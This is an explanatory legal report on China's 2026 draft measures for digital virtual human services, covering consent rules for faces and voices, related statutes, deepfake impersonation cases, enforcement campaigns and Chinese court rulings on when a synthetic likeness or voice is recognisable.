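# Consent for likeness and voice in China's 2026 draft rules on digital virtual humans

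## What the draft proposes and where it stands

A digital virtual human is a computer-generated figure that looks like a person and can speak, move or hold a conversation on a screen. Companies in China use them to present news, answer bank customers and sell goods on live video. Some have invented faces, while others copy a real person, with or without that person's agreement. On 3 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, published the Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services (Draft for Comments), or Draft Measures. The draft would require anyone building a digital virtual human from a real person's face, voice or other sensitive data to get that person's consent first.

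The Draft Measures are not yet binding, but two national statutes already in force, the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), require much of the same consent. A company that waits for the CAC to finalize the draft before asking for consent may therefore be breaking the law.

### What counts as a digital virtual human

The depicted person is the real human whose traits a digital figure reproduces. For example, a cosmetics brand might record a popular livestream host's face, voice and gestures and train a model on the recordings, so that the copy can sell lipstick while the host sleeps. The host is the depicted person. A shop's app might also use a digital figure to answer questions about refunds. If a designer made up the face, there is usually nobody whose consent is needed. If the shop modelled it on an employee, that employee is a depicted person too.

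Both fall within the CAC's definition. *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a guide for retailers by the lawyer Huang Chunlin, reproduces it from the draft's closing chapter. Under the definition, a digital virtual human exists outside the physical world, is made using graphics, digital image processing or artificial intelligence, and is driven by either a real person or computation. It simulates human appearance and has features such as a voice, behaviour, an ability to interact or a personality.

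That wording excludes humanoid robots, because they are physical. It covers a digital puppet that a hidden performer controls live through motion capture, even if no AI writes its lines. On a plain reading, the Draft Measures also exclude a cloned voice that narrates audiobooks with no figure on the screen, because it simulates nobody's appearance. The person whose voice was cloned could still rely on the Civil Code.

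According to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China opened consultation on draft Administrative Measures*, the draft applies to organisations and individuals that use digital virtual humans to provide internet information services to the public within China. The audience's location seems to matter more than the company's. An avatar that only a firm's own staff see in a training video would probably fall outside the Draft Measures, though other laws could still apply.

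### Who would have duties

The CAC defines three regulated roles, which Ma (2026) translates in *Analysis of China's Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services*. A service provider offers digital virtual human services. A technical supporter supplies the technology behind them, such as the model or the speech engine. A service user uses the service to produce, copy or publish information. "Service user" is misleading in English, because it means the brand that puts the cloned host on air, not the shopper who watches. Platforms that carry the content, such as the video app Douyin, also have duties, so 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) count four responsible parties in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

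Lawyers already disagree on how to classify an ordinary business. Ma counts companies that deploy virtual customer-service staff as service providers. 黄 would usually class a brand as a service user, but possibly as a provider if it lets the public create or publish virtual humans through its own site or app. The shop with the refund avatar could therefore be classed as either.

The disagreement matters less for consent, because the consent duty in Article 7 falls on "any organisation or individual", whatever its role. A brand could not answer a complaint from its former host by saying that the software vendor was responsible. On disclosure, content review and emergency response, 段 and colleagues read the draft as placing the same responsibilities on service users as on providers.

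### What each consent rule protects

Two bodies of Chinese law protect a person's face, and most of the confusion about the draft comes from treating them as one.

Personality rights are the Civil Code rights that attach to a person as such. In *虚拟数字人系列之二*, 何, 宋 and colleagues write that these include the rights to life, body, health, name, portrait, reputation, honour and privacy, and point out that a virtual human has none of its own. The portrait right is the right to control the making, use and publication of one's recognisable image. The Civil Code protects voice by applying the portrait rules to it by reference, not through a separate right, and the resulting protection can be called a "voice interest". Both protections depend on recognisability, meaning whether people can identify the real person from the image or voice.

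The other body of law is data protection. Personal information is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Under the PIPL, it is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm someone, and this includes biometric data such as a face template. A company that relies on consent to process sensitive personal information needs separate consent, which means the person agrees to that one processing activity on its own and not as part of general terms of service.

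Article 7 of the Draft Measures is a data protection rule. According to 黄, anyone who uses a natural person's sensitive personal information for modelling, image generation, scene construction or similar work must fully inform that person and lawfully obtain their separate consent. The use of sensitive data triggers this requirement, whether or not the finished figure resembles anyone.

A different rule covers resemblance. CGTN (2026), the English-language channel of China's state broadcaster, reports that nobody may provide a virtual human whom others could identify as a particular real person, by name, image or voice, without that person's consent. AI CERTs, a certification vendor, numbers this rule Article 8 and says it covers "highly similar" figures. The number and the phrase are worth checking against the CAC's own text before citing them in a contract. The consent requirement itself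 is better supported. In the newspaper commentary *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用*, the Nankai University law professor Chen Bing (陈, 2026) also reads the draft as forbidding anyone to model a specific person's portrait or voice without consent. Chen refers only to "consent", not "separate consent".

Most English-language coverage misses these distinctions. Biometric Update's *China's draft rules on AI 'virtual humans' target biometric deepfakes* says the CAC is "mandating explicit consent" for a person's likeness, voice or other personal data, and Li (2026), in China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*, uses the same shorthand. This is wrong in a way that could cost someone money. Article 14 of the PIPL already requires every consent to be informed, voluntary and explicit, so "explicit" adds nothing for sensitive data. A host who ticks a box under forty pages of platform terms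 may have consented explicitly, but the brand would still lack the separate consent that the draft's Article 7 requires. The shorthand also overstates the scope of the duty, because "other personal data" includes much that is not sensitive.

Three cases show how the rules come apart:

- A studio trains a model on face scans of five hundred volunteers and blends them into a face that resembles none of them. Article 7 applies to every scan, and the likeness rule applies to nobody.
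- An animator sculpts a figure by hand, from memory, and every viewer takes it for a famous singer. The animator may have processed no biometric data at all, so Article 7 has little to grip, but the singer's consent is missing under the likeness rule.
- The cosmetics brand clones its host. Both rules apply, and the brand needs a permission that covers the host's data as well as the host's likeness.

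### The rest of the rights chapter

The Draft Measures have 27 articles in five chapters, according to 中国之声's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026), a China National Radio report. The chapters cover general provisions, rights protection, service standards, supervision and legal liability, and supplementary matters. The consent rules are in the rights chapter, next to a general ban on infringing anyone's portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information rights. 段 and colleagues add that nobody may violate another's personality rights by making a figure ugly or defacing it, so consent to being copied does not cover mockery.

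The same chapter covers people whom a simple "ask the person" rule would miss. Digital Policy Alert reports that a parent or guardian would have to give the separate consent for a child under fourteen. The CAC has also included rules on the personality interests of the dead and protection for publicly known pen names, stage names and online names. 段 and colleagues describe the protection of names as an extension. It is modest at most, because the Civil Code already treats a well-known stage name much like a legal name where someone else's use of it would confuse the public, as 何 and colleagues show.

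The draft would allow consent to be withdrawn. The company would then have to delete the personal information and cancel the virtual human, unless the parties had agreed otherwise about the cancellation. Digital Policy Alert attributes the right of withdrawal to "users", which is confusing because "service user" is a defined role in the draft. 段 and colleagues attribute the right to the natural person who consented.

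Most of the remaining articles have little to do with consent. Article 13 would require a prominent label containing the words "digital human" for as long as the figure is on display. Providers could not offer anyone under 18 a "virtual intimate relationship" (Reuters, *China moves to regulate digital humans, bans addictive services for children*, 2026). Nobody could use a virtual human to get past face recognition, voice recognition or other identity checks. Article 14 is relevant to consent because it would limit data processing to specific purposes and lawfully sourced data, and recordings that a brand took without permission would be unlikely to qualify. Article 24 sets out the fines.

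### Which instruments bind anyone

People who negotiate these permissions will have to deal with at least seven documents with different legal force. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), another Han Kun overview, explains that national laws set the framework and regulators add departmental rules and lower-ranking normative documents for particular uses of AI.

| Instrument | Issuer and rank | Position in December 2026 |
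|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | National People's Congress; statute | In force since January 2021 |
| PIPL | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress; statute | In force since November 2021 |
| Deep Synthesis Provisions | CAC with two ministries; departmental rule | In force since 10 January 2023 |
| Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction | CAC with four other departments; departmental rule | In force since 15 July 2026 |
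| SPC Opinion on disputes involving AI | Supreme People's Court; guidance to judges | Issued on 7 September 2026 |
| Standard on sensitive personal information | Recommended national standard | In effect since 1 November 2025, voluntary |
| Draft Measures | CAC; draft of a departmental rule | No binding force |

Under China's Legislation Law, a department such as the CAC may not add to people's duties without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation. The CAC must therefore base its consent rules on the Civil Code and the PIPL, and if the final text departed from them, the statutes would prevail. This is also why so little of Article 7 is new; Article 29 of the PIPL already requires separate consent for sensitive personal information. Mondaq describes the draft as extending existing rules on deep synthesis, AI-generated content and personal information to digital avatars, which seems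 right.

The nearest binding rule is the CAC's 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*), which cover software that generates or alters text, images, sound and virtual figures. Under Article 14, providers of tools for editing faces or voices must prompt users to inform the person whose face or voice they edit and to obtain that person's separate consent. The vendor of the cosmetics brand's cloning software has had this duty since January 2023.

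The SPC Opinion, a document of 24 articles, is not a binding judicial interpretation, because the Supreme People's Court keeps a closed list of forms for those and an "opinion" is not on it. Judges can be expected to follow the document in a case about a cloned face, but a claimant still has to sue under the Civil Code or the PIPL. The national standard that sorts data into sensitive and ordinary is weaker still. It is a recommended guideline, as Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes into Effect November 1* (2025) notes, so enforcement may vary.

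Readers can easily mistake the Interim Measures for the Draft Measures because the CAC published them a week apart. The Interim Measures cover AI companions that maintain lasting emotional relationships with users. They came out in final form on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July, as 郭 (2026) reported that day in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*. A report that China's "virtual human rules" entered into force in July 2026 almost certainly refers to these measures. According to 段 and colleagues, the Interim Measures address whether an AI may behave like a human, while the Draft Measures address whether people will take it for a particular person. A chatbot that speaks as a customer's dead father, with the father's face, would raise both questions.

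### From April to December 2026

The CAC took comments on the Draft Measures until 6 May 2026. Digital Watch's *China closes consultation on digital virtual human services* recorded the end of the consultation. Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* then listed the text as "processing consultation". On 5 August, 陈 still called it a draft for comments and urged the authorities to put it into effect soon.

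No final version had been found by early December 2026, but one may exist. Anyone about to sign a likeness contract should check the CAC's website that day.

The Deep Synthesis Provisions give a rough idea of how long it might take to finalize the rules. The CAC published that draft, translated in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Deep Synthesis Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2022), in late January 2022 and issued the final order on 25 November. Ten months from April 2026 would be about February 2027, though one precedent is a weak basis for a forecast. The notice period may be a better guide for planning. Companies had less than seven weeks between the final Deep Synthesis order and its effective date, and about three months for the Interim Measures. Either period would be tight for a brand that had to go back to every host, model and employee it had already cloned.

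## The impersonation cases that preceded the draft

For more than a year before the CAC published the Draft Measures, sellers in China had been using people's faces without permission in livestream shopping, where a host presents products on live video and viewers buy them in the app. Fraudsters and drama producers were also copying faces. The cases harmed different people, and a consent rule protects the person whose face is copied much more than the viewer who is deceived by the copy.

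### Public figures cloned to sell goods

Zhang Wenhong is a Shanghai infectious-disease doctor whom many Chinese people came to trust during the Covid pandemic. In late 2024 somebody used an AI clone of him to sell protein bars on a livestream. Zheng, in *315聚焦|AI虚假带货“围猎”银发族*, a news report on AI sales pitches aimed at older people, writes that many older viewers believed the clone was real and forwarded it to their family chat groups. The seller sold nearly 1,200 units. That December the messaging app WeChat banned 209 accounts for using AI to impersonate well-known people in marketing and removed 532 pieces of content, according to TechNode's *WeChat bans 209 accounts allegedly using AI to impersonate public figures* (2024).

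Impersonation was a bigger problem for Yu Donglai, who founded the supermarket chain Pangdonglai. Accounts that copied his face and voice multiplied on Douyin in the first quarter of 2025. By 8 September the platform had banned more than 1,000 of them and passed evidence to regulators, according to Deep News' *TikTok Bans Over 1,000 Accounts in Crackdown on AI Impersonators* (2025). The headline mistakenly names TikTok, Douyin's overseas sister app. Regulators in the city of Quanzhou fined one company 150,000 yuan and confiscated its illegal gains, according to the OECD's *Douyin Bans Over 1,000 AI-Generated Fake Accounts Impersonating Yu Donglai* (2025). The OECD's incident database uses AI to summarise news reports, so its entries are more useful for finding those reports than as evidence on fine detail.

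The best-documented case is that of the actress Wen Zhengrong. In early November 2025, she appeared to be hosting three early-morning livestreams at once, wearing different outfits and selling different products. Jiang (2025), in *AI deepfakes spur calls for more control*, cites state media's account that merchants either clipped old videos and screen recordings or used software to alter the picture and voice in footage of her earlier livestreams. Wen's team reported about 50 fake accounts in one day, but some disappeared and soon returned in another form.

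Wen also tried arguing with a clone. Park (2026), in *Chinese actors under siege from AI fake videos*, recounts that she lost access to the chat as soon as she called the host a fake. "It is hard to prove that I am myself," she told state television. (Park's English text is a machine translation and garbles her name.)

Douyin responded that it had started a special campaign in October and had since acted against 11,000 creator accounts, taken down more than 6,700 products and removed over 10,000 videos that faked Wen. It also froze some sellers' proceeds, which probably hurts them more than losing an account. Li Liang, a deputy president of Douyin Group, denied that the fake livestreams had run on Douyin. Both statements can be true, because the removed videos may have been recorded clips rather than livestreams, but neither Douyin nor Li said where viewers who had bought face cream from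 a fake Wen could complain.

### Private people fooled, and private people copied

In May 2023 police in Baotou, Inner Mongolia, reported that a fraudster had used face-swapping software on a video call to pose as a businessman's friend. The businessman transferred 4.3 million yuan, most of which the authorities recovered. Two years later the CAC was still targeting people who used AI to "impersonate relatives and friends" for fraud, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026). These frauds are a weak argument for the draft's consent rules in particular, because someone planning that kind of theft won't ask the friend for separate consent.

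In late March 2026 several bloggers, including models and enthusiasts of traditional Chinese dress, accused the makers of *Peach Blossom Hairpin*, an AI-generated costume drama series, of copying their faces, clothes and make-up. *Outcry over AI images in drama series* (Cao, 2026) reports that the series by then had more than 40 million views on Hongguo, a short-drama app owned by Douyin's parent company, ByteDance. An influencer called Baicai said the show had taken his likeness from New Year photos he had posted publicly, according to Sixth Tone's *China Issues Draft Regulations on AI Copyright Infringement*. The producer gave at least one of the copied faces to an unsympathetic character, so the harm went beyond the loss of a modelling fee.

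After a 72-hour review, Hongguo found that the producer could not show it had used the material properly. It removed the whole series and barred the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days (TechNode, *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims*, 2026). That is a short ban for a series with an audience of that size. The producer has not confirmed using the bloggers' photos, but Hongguo could act without confirmation because it required the producer to prove permission rather than the bloggers to prove copying. In court, a blogger would first have to show that the public could recognise the face.

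### Performers replaced, and their statement of 2 April

In April 2025 the makers of a short drama replaced an actress's face with that of Dilraba Dilmurat, one of China's best-known actresses, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized AI Face-Swap Sparks Legal Fury in China* (2025). Around the same time, someone used deepfake technology to counterfeit the stage play *Green Snake*. Fans and the National Theatre called for legal action.

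The OECD's *AI Voice Cloning Causes Economic Harm to Chinese Voice Actors* (2026) describes voice actors losing contracts and income to unauthorised clones of their voices. Screen actors faced pressure from the low cost of AI production. Industry sources told Sixth Tone that an entire AI-generated short drama costs a few thousand yuan and takes less than five days to make. A top human actor often charges 15,000 to 30,000 yuan a day. City News Service's *Actors Body Hits Out At Rampant AI Cloning of Voice, Image* (2026) gives a higher figure of 1,000 yuan a minute, which would put a 72-episode series like *Peach Blossom Hairpin* well above a few thousand yuan. On either figure, a producer saves a lot by not hiring a cast.

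The Actors Committee of the China Federation of Radio and Television Associations, a national industry body, issued its statement on 2 April 2026, the day before the CAC published the draft. The committee said that nobody may collect, use, synthesise or distribute a performer's image or voice without formal authorisation, even in clips labelled "non-commercial", "public interest" or "derivative work". It also objected to companies training AI models on existing films and television without the actors' consent. It wanted platforms to verify AI content, take down illicit works immediately, keep data on synthesised material and cooperate with investigations, and it promised to support actors who sued platforms for neglecting oversight.

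Park reports that the committee backed lawful uses of AI and called for transparent ways to license faces and voices and to share the revenue. It probably did so partly because actors have little bargaining power. Some actors told City News Service that their portraits could be bought for 500 yuan. An actor who sells at that price has consented, however bad the deal, so a rule that only requires consent would not help that actor much.

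The committee cannot make law, but others took similar steps within days. By 6 April the studios of three actors, Yi Yangqianxi, Zhang Jingyi and Deng Wei, had complained publicly about AI dramas that used the actors' likenesses, and all three had hired lawyers. That day Hongguo said it had dealt with 670 short dramas for misusing AI-generated material, according to China Daily's *AI misusers must face harsher music* (2026).

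### Sexual and defamatory fakes

Sexual fakes have produced fewer named cases, probably because victims have good reason to stay anonymous. Most of the evidence comes from enforcement. The China Media Project reports that the CAC's 2025 campaign targeted tutorials for "one click undress" apps, which generate a nude image from an ordinary photograph. Shanghai's internet regulator listed such tools among six kinds of violation, alongside unauthorised face and voice cloning. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that the crackdown had removed more than 820,000 posts by mid-June. That total covers all six kinds of violation, not only sexual fakes.

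The CAC described specific fakes in its notice of 6 November 2026, seven months after the draft. One account on the video app Kuaishou had generated scenes of well-known people dancing vulgarly and touching intimately, to attract followers and make money. Two WeChat accounts had applied AI effects to celebrities' photos to spread false rumours, including one about Alzheimer's disease. The CAC partly masked the account names and did not name the victims.

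### The enforcement campaigns

A year before the draft, the CAC was already acting against impersonators and treating cloning without consent as a violation. On 30 April 2025 it launched a three-month national campaign against AI misuse, in two phases (China Daily, 2025). Officials first targeted people who cloned or edited others' faces and voices without consent, sold face-swapping tools or taught others to make deepfakes. In the second phase, they targeted people who used AI to impersonate experts, entrepreneurs and celebrities.

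| Announced or reported | Target | Items removed | Accounts penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2025 | AI misuse of all kinds, first phase | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| 14 November 2025 | AI copies of public figures used in marketing | over 8,700 | over 11,000 |
| February 2026 | AI content without labels, including impersonation | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
| September 2026 | Harmful AI content of all kinds | over 5.6 million | 49,000 |
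| 6 November 2026 | AI copies of public figures | over 47,000 | 3,961 |

These totals are poor evidence of how much impersonation there was. *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (Jiang, 2025), the source of the June figures, also reports a claim that platforms in Zhejiang province alone had intercepted 25.5 million items and queries. That is about 26 times the national total, so officials must have counted different things. The February and September figures, from TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026) and the OECD's *China Cracks Down on Harmful AI-Generated Content* (2026), mix impersonation with fabricated news and other violations.

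Only the two November rows are specifically about copies of public figures. *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content* (Jiang, 2025) gives the 2025 account total, and *China* (Digital Policy Alert, 2025) gives the item count. Douyin announced the same round number, 11,000 accounts, shortly before the CAC did. The CAC's national figure may therefore be largely Douyin's own, and adding the two could count the same accounts twice.

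Between the two Novembers, the number of accounts fell by almost two thirds, while the number of items rose more than fivefold. Fewer impersonators may have been posting more, or the CAC may have changed how it counted. In November 2026 the CAC was still finding accounts on WeChat, Douyin and Xiaohongshu that used celebrities' faces and synthetic voices to sell goods, and some had started using photographs of the celebrities' relatives.

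### Why the law in force had not stopped it

The Deep Synthesis Provisions already applied to these cases, and courts had already ruled for a voice artist and for an actress whose face two companies had swapped into a drama. Breaking the law was still easy. Wen's staff said that merchants could make a clone from brief footage with the AI functions in ordinary video-editing apps. Deep News reported that people who could not do this could look for custom face-swapping on Xianyu, a second-hand trading site.

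Copies also spread faster than anyone could report them. Li Ya, a lawyer at Zhongwen Law Firm, told Jiang that merchants "can open new accounts at will and face almost no cost for infringement". China Daily added in its editorial that by the time a platform removes a video, its creators have already profited from the attention and can easily rebrand and carry on.

Victims also had trouble proving that they had been copied. The lawyer Zhao Zhanling told Cao that producers often call a resemblance a coincidence, and that collecting evidence, notarising it and going to court can cost more than an ordinary person can afford. AI content often draws on large datasets, which makes the copying harder for a victim to identify. Voice theft is even harder to prove. The head of an AI company said that whether someone has stolen a voice is often a "percentage question", and a voice actor can spend tens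 of thousands of yuan on voiceprint verification without getting a definite answer. Since September 2025 Chinese rules have required clear labels on synthetic faces and videos, but some merchants put the label in a corner or cover it up.

Police could act under existing law when they could identify the person responsible. In Datong, they put a man named Xing in administrative detention for using an AI copy of Cheng Liwen, chair of Taiwan's Kuomintang party, to sell goods on a livestream, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Use of AI-Generated Celebrity Likeness in Livestream Sales Leads to Detention* (2026). The OECD logged the case in May 2026, when the draft had no legal force.

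Li Dongsheng, the chairman of the electronics maker TCL and a deputy to the National People's Congress, put more of the blame on the rules. Zheng reports that Li told the congress in March 2025 that China's rules on deepfake fraud did not yet form a system and lacked workable detail and clear penalties. Li had a point about whom the rules bind, because the consent article in the Deep Synthesis Provisions applies to the provider of the editing tool and not to the merchant who uses it, though the merchant may well have broken the Civil Code. The draft would close that gap but would not make the merchant easier to find.

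### Whether the cases produced the draft

Lawyers and reporters have mostly treated the draft as a response to cases like these, though they are inferring the CAC's motives. Ma describes infringers who use the speed and scale of AI to evade enforcement, then writes that the CAC released the draft in response. Biometric Update says the consent clauses are clearly aimed at deepfakes. Sixth Tone places the draft "amid growing pressure from the entertainment industry", and its headline describes the issue as one of copyright, which is separate from a person's right in their own face.

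The official explanation covers more than impersonation. According to Li, in China Daily, the CAC said it wanted to promote the healthy and standardised development of digital human services while protecting the public interest and online order. The authorities listed impersonation of public figures among their concerns, along with fraud, misleading advertising and violations of personal rights. Li's article does not link the draft to Wen, Zhang or any other victim. Du Cuilan, deputy director of China's national computer emergency response centre, warned that digital humans could spread rumours, incite crime or "maliciously induce consumption". Those are mainly dangers to the audience, although Du also spoke of protecting personal information and reputation. CGTN emphasised children and addiction.

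The actors' statement came one day before the draft, and the bloggers' complaints about *Peach Blossom Hairpin* came only days earlier. The CAC could hardly have written 27 articles in response and cleared them for publication in that time. The Zhang, Yu and Wen cases came early enough to have influenced the draft. The CAC knew about the fake livestreams, because it announced penalties for AI impersonation in livestream sales within days of the Wen story.

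The Draft Measures may instead have come from a broader effort to regulate AI. Within a few weeks in spring 2026, Chinese authorities issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI, ethics-review rules from ten departments and a set of standards for humanoid robots. Lawyers at Han Kun (2026) see the Draft Measures as filling the gap between the rules for AI that converses and those for AI that has a physical body. If they are right, the CAC would probably have written rules for virtual humans in 2026 even if nobody had cloned Wen.

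Each explanation fits different parts of the draft. The ban on virtual intimate relationships for minors fits the wider programme on human-like AI and has nothing to do with celebrity clones. The consent rules closely match the livestream cases, as does the decision to hold the merchant responsible as well as the software company. Most likely, the wider programme determined when the draft appeared, and the impersonation cases influenced its rights chapter.

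The fines are harder to explain as a response to the cases. Article 24, as Ma summarizes it, sets an ordinary maximum of 100,000 yuan and a higher band for violations that endanger life and health. The company in Quanzhou had already paid more than that ordinary maximum in 2025, under laws then in force. The CAC may have had little choice, because the State Council limits the fines that a department can set in its own rules.

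## Deciding whether consent is needed

Under the Civil Code, anyone who builds a digital figure or synthetic voice needs a real person's consent if other people can recognise that person in it, unless one of a few exceptions applies. Most disputes are about whether the person is recognisable, and the outcomes are not always easy to predict. Chinese judges have found a person recognisable in an anime drawing, but not in a synthetic voice that software rated as up to 95% similar.

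### The articles on faces and voices

Article 1018 gives every natural person the right to make, use and publish their own portrait and to let others do so. It defines a portrait as an external image, shown on some medium through video, sculpture, painting or similar means, from which people can identify a particular person. 何 and colleagues say recognisability is usually the most important part of the definition. The medium hardly matters, so a 3D model in a game engine can be a portrait just as a photograph can. An employee whose face a shop has used for an avatar that handles refunds has the same right as a film star, though probably a smaller claim for damages.

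Article 1019 requires consent to make, use or publish someone's portrait, unless a law provides otherwise. A studio therefore needs a singer's consent to make a digital copy of them, even if it never uses or publishes the copy. The article also forbids infringing the portrait right by vilifying or defacing an image, or by forging it with information technology. Legislators added the forgery wording to address deepfakes.

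Under another paragraph of Article 1019, someone who owns the rights in a portrait, such as a photographer, still cannot publish, copy, distribute, rent out or exhibit it unless the person in it agrees.

The need for consent does not depend on whether the use is for profit. The General Principles of the Civil Law, which the Civil Code replaced, barred people from using a citizen's portrait without consent only if the use was for profit. The many "non-commercial" labels on Chinese video sites suggest that people still think the old rule applies. The Hubei lawyer Mi Saijun told xdplus.cn (2026) that such a label does not excuse using a cloned voice outside the statutory exceptions.

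A single sentence in the second paragraph of Article 1023 extends these rules to voice, so readers have to substitute "voice" for "portrait" in Articles 1018 to 1020. Read this way, the Code forbids anyone to generate, use or disclose a voice without consent. China Daily reports that the Code does this "explicitly", but no sentence in the Code states the prohibition. The Code also doesn't explain how people recognise a voice, so the courts have had to work that out.

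### When people can recognise a face

The Beijing Internet Court, which hears disputes that arise online, published eight AI cases as models for other judges in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025). According to China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence*, such "typical cases" are authoritative guidance but not binding precedent. Two of the eight, the voice actor's case and the AI companion case below, deserve more weight than the rest because the Supreme People's Court also included them in its selections.

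One of the less prominent cases is the most useful for questions about faces. Liao, a short-video blogger with a large following, wore traditional-style dress in videos. A company took the videos without permission, replaced Liao's face with other people's, and offered the results to paying users as face-swap templates in an app. The make-up, hair, clothes, movements, lighting and camera cuts stayed the same.

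The judges found no infringement of Liao's portrait right. They accepted that a portrait can extend beyond the face to a distinctive body part, a voice or a highly identifiable movement. But they reasoned that make-up and costume are separable from the person who wears them, and that viewers of the templates would have identified somebody other than Liao. Liao still won an apology and damages on data protection grounds, because the company had processed Liao's face data to remove the face. Under the court's reasoning on portrait rights, copied clothes and make-up would not be enough to support a portrait claim by the bloggers who complained about *Peach Blossom Hairpin*.

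Cheng, a member of a WeChat group for photographers, had an easier time. Another member, Sun, ran Cheng's profile picture through an AI tool, which produced an anime figure in revealing clothes, and posted it to the group. The judges found that the face shape, pose and styling closely matched the photograph, and that group members could tell from these and the surrounding conversation who it was. They treated recognition within this one group as enough. In another case that 何 and colleagues describe, a well-known performer's silhouette counted as a portrait because the accompanying article made clear whose it was.

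Anyone checking a design should view it as the audience will, with the caption, product and background in place, because a face that nobody recognises in the design file may become recognisable beside a slogan from a singer's best-known song.

### Yin, whose recordings became a product

Yin, a voice actor, discovered that several well-known apps carried works narrated in what sounded like her voice. She had never agreed to let anyone clone it. She traced the narration to a text-to-speech product, which reads aloud any text a customer enters.

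According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary, a cultural media company had hired Yin to make sound recordings and held the copyright in them. It passed the audio to a software company, which used only one of her recordings to build the product and sold it through another company's cloud platform. A reseller bought it there for the technology company whose platform Yin had found. Yin sued all five companies.

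The judges first had to decide whether an artificial voice could be Yin's. They reasoned that a human voice is distinctive and stable enough for a listener who has heard it repeatedly or over a long time to identify the speaker. A synthetic voice is recognisable if the general public, or the public in the relevant field, can connect it with a particular person by its timbre, intonation and pronunciation style. The judges examined the product in court and found it highly consistent with Yin's voice. The software company had used only her voice to make it, which also helped her case.

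The media company argued, in effect, that its ownership of the recordings let it use them however it liked. The judges disagreed, holding that the company's copyright did not include a right to let others use AI on Yin's voice, so its data agreement gave the software company no valid permission. A photographer is in the same position with a portrait under Article 1019. A brand that has paid the same actor to narrate its advertisements for ten years may own all the audio and still need the actor's consent before training a model on it.

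In April 2024 the court ordered the media company and the software company to compensate Yin for her economic losses. Press reports at the time put the amount at 250,000 yuan, but the court's published summary does not include it. The software company and the technology company also had to apologise in writing, though the technology company owed no damages because the judges did not consider it at fault. The media company did not have to apologise, probably because Yin had not asked it to. None of the parties appealed, and the ruling became final, according to ciplawyer.cn's *China’s first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (2024).

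### Shi, who lost

A voice actor called Shi brought a similar claim in June 2024, against the operator of a dubbing app over one of its AI voices, and got nothing. Shi had asked for 70,000 yuan in economic losses, 5,000 yuan for mental distress and 4,500 yuan in legal fees. Voiceprint software had scored the AI voice as between 88.32% and 95.35% similar to Shi's. In response, the company ran other voices through the same software, which scored a man's voice and a woman's voice as more than 60% similar.

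The judges did not trust the software after that. They also held that the legal question was whether ordinary people could connect the voice with Shi just by listening, without technical help or a picture. Shi's delivery changed from script to script, which weakened the connection. The company produced a recording contract and voice authorisations from other people, and Shi had no other evidence of copying. The judges said that a person in those circumstances has to tolerate a reasonably similar synthetic voice.

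This account comes from the company's lawyer, in *科技法治典型案例集*, a casebook from a Beijing municipal Party committee office. The company won, and its lawyer may have made the reasoning look tidier than it was. The account is still hard to reconcile with Yin's case, where recognition by people in the relevant field was enough. The judges in Shi's case apparently asked only whether the general public would recognize the voice. This difference can decide a voice actor's claim, because casting directors and other actors may recognize a voice within seconds, while millions of people who have heard it in dramas couldn't name its owner. The company's lawyer concedes that courts could take the industry's perception into account for people who work with their voices.

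Yin's case is the better guide, because the Supreme People's Court chose it. But the results probably differ mainly because everyone in Yin's case knew where the voice came from, while nobody in Shi's case proved it. Strictly, recognition depends on what listeners hear, not on what the engineers used. But a judge who knows that a company built a voice from one person's recordings will find it much easier to hear that person in it. A company in that position should assume that it needs consent, even if its staff think the voice sounds generic.

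### The AI companion built by its users

In the AI companion case, the defendant ran a phone app for keeping household accounts. Users could create an "AI companion", give it a name and profile picture, and choose its relationship to them, such as boyfriend, sister or mother. Many chose a famous television presenter surnamed He and uploaded his pictures. The case involved no realistic moving figure.

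Besides storing the pictures, the company used an algorithm to sort the companions by relationship and recommend the presenter's character to other users. It also let users "train" the character by uploading text, portraits and animated expressions, and some users helped review these uploads. The software then sent people flirtatious lines and stickers of the presenter's face to suit the conversation.

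The judges found that the company had infringed the presenter's rights in his name and portrait. Looking at the character as a whole, they held that the app had projected his name, image and personality traits onto an AI figure. They also found that the company had infringed his general personality right, because users could assign him any relationship they liked and feel that they were really interacting with him. That right protects dignity and personal freedom where no more specific right fits. So a company deciding whether it needs consent has to check a character's name, manner and backstory as well as its picture.

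The company argued that its users had done the copying. The court rejected this because the company's rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged those users, which made it a content provider rather than a neutral supplier of technology. The court ordered a public apology and damages for economic loss and mental distress, which press reports put at a little over 200,000 yuan in total. The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal. An app that only let people upload a profile picture might have had a better defence, but few companies now selling custom avatars could say that their products do only that.

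### Article 4 of the SPC Opinion

Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, writes that Chinese courts had sometimes reached differing outcomes on who is liable when AI causes harm. The SPC Opinion of September 2026 is meant to make them more consistent. At the press conference, Si Yanli, a deputy director of the court's research office, set out the part of Article 4 that protects the living, which China Youth Daily (2026), in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*, reproduces. (The drafters added a rule on the dead late in the process.)

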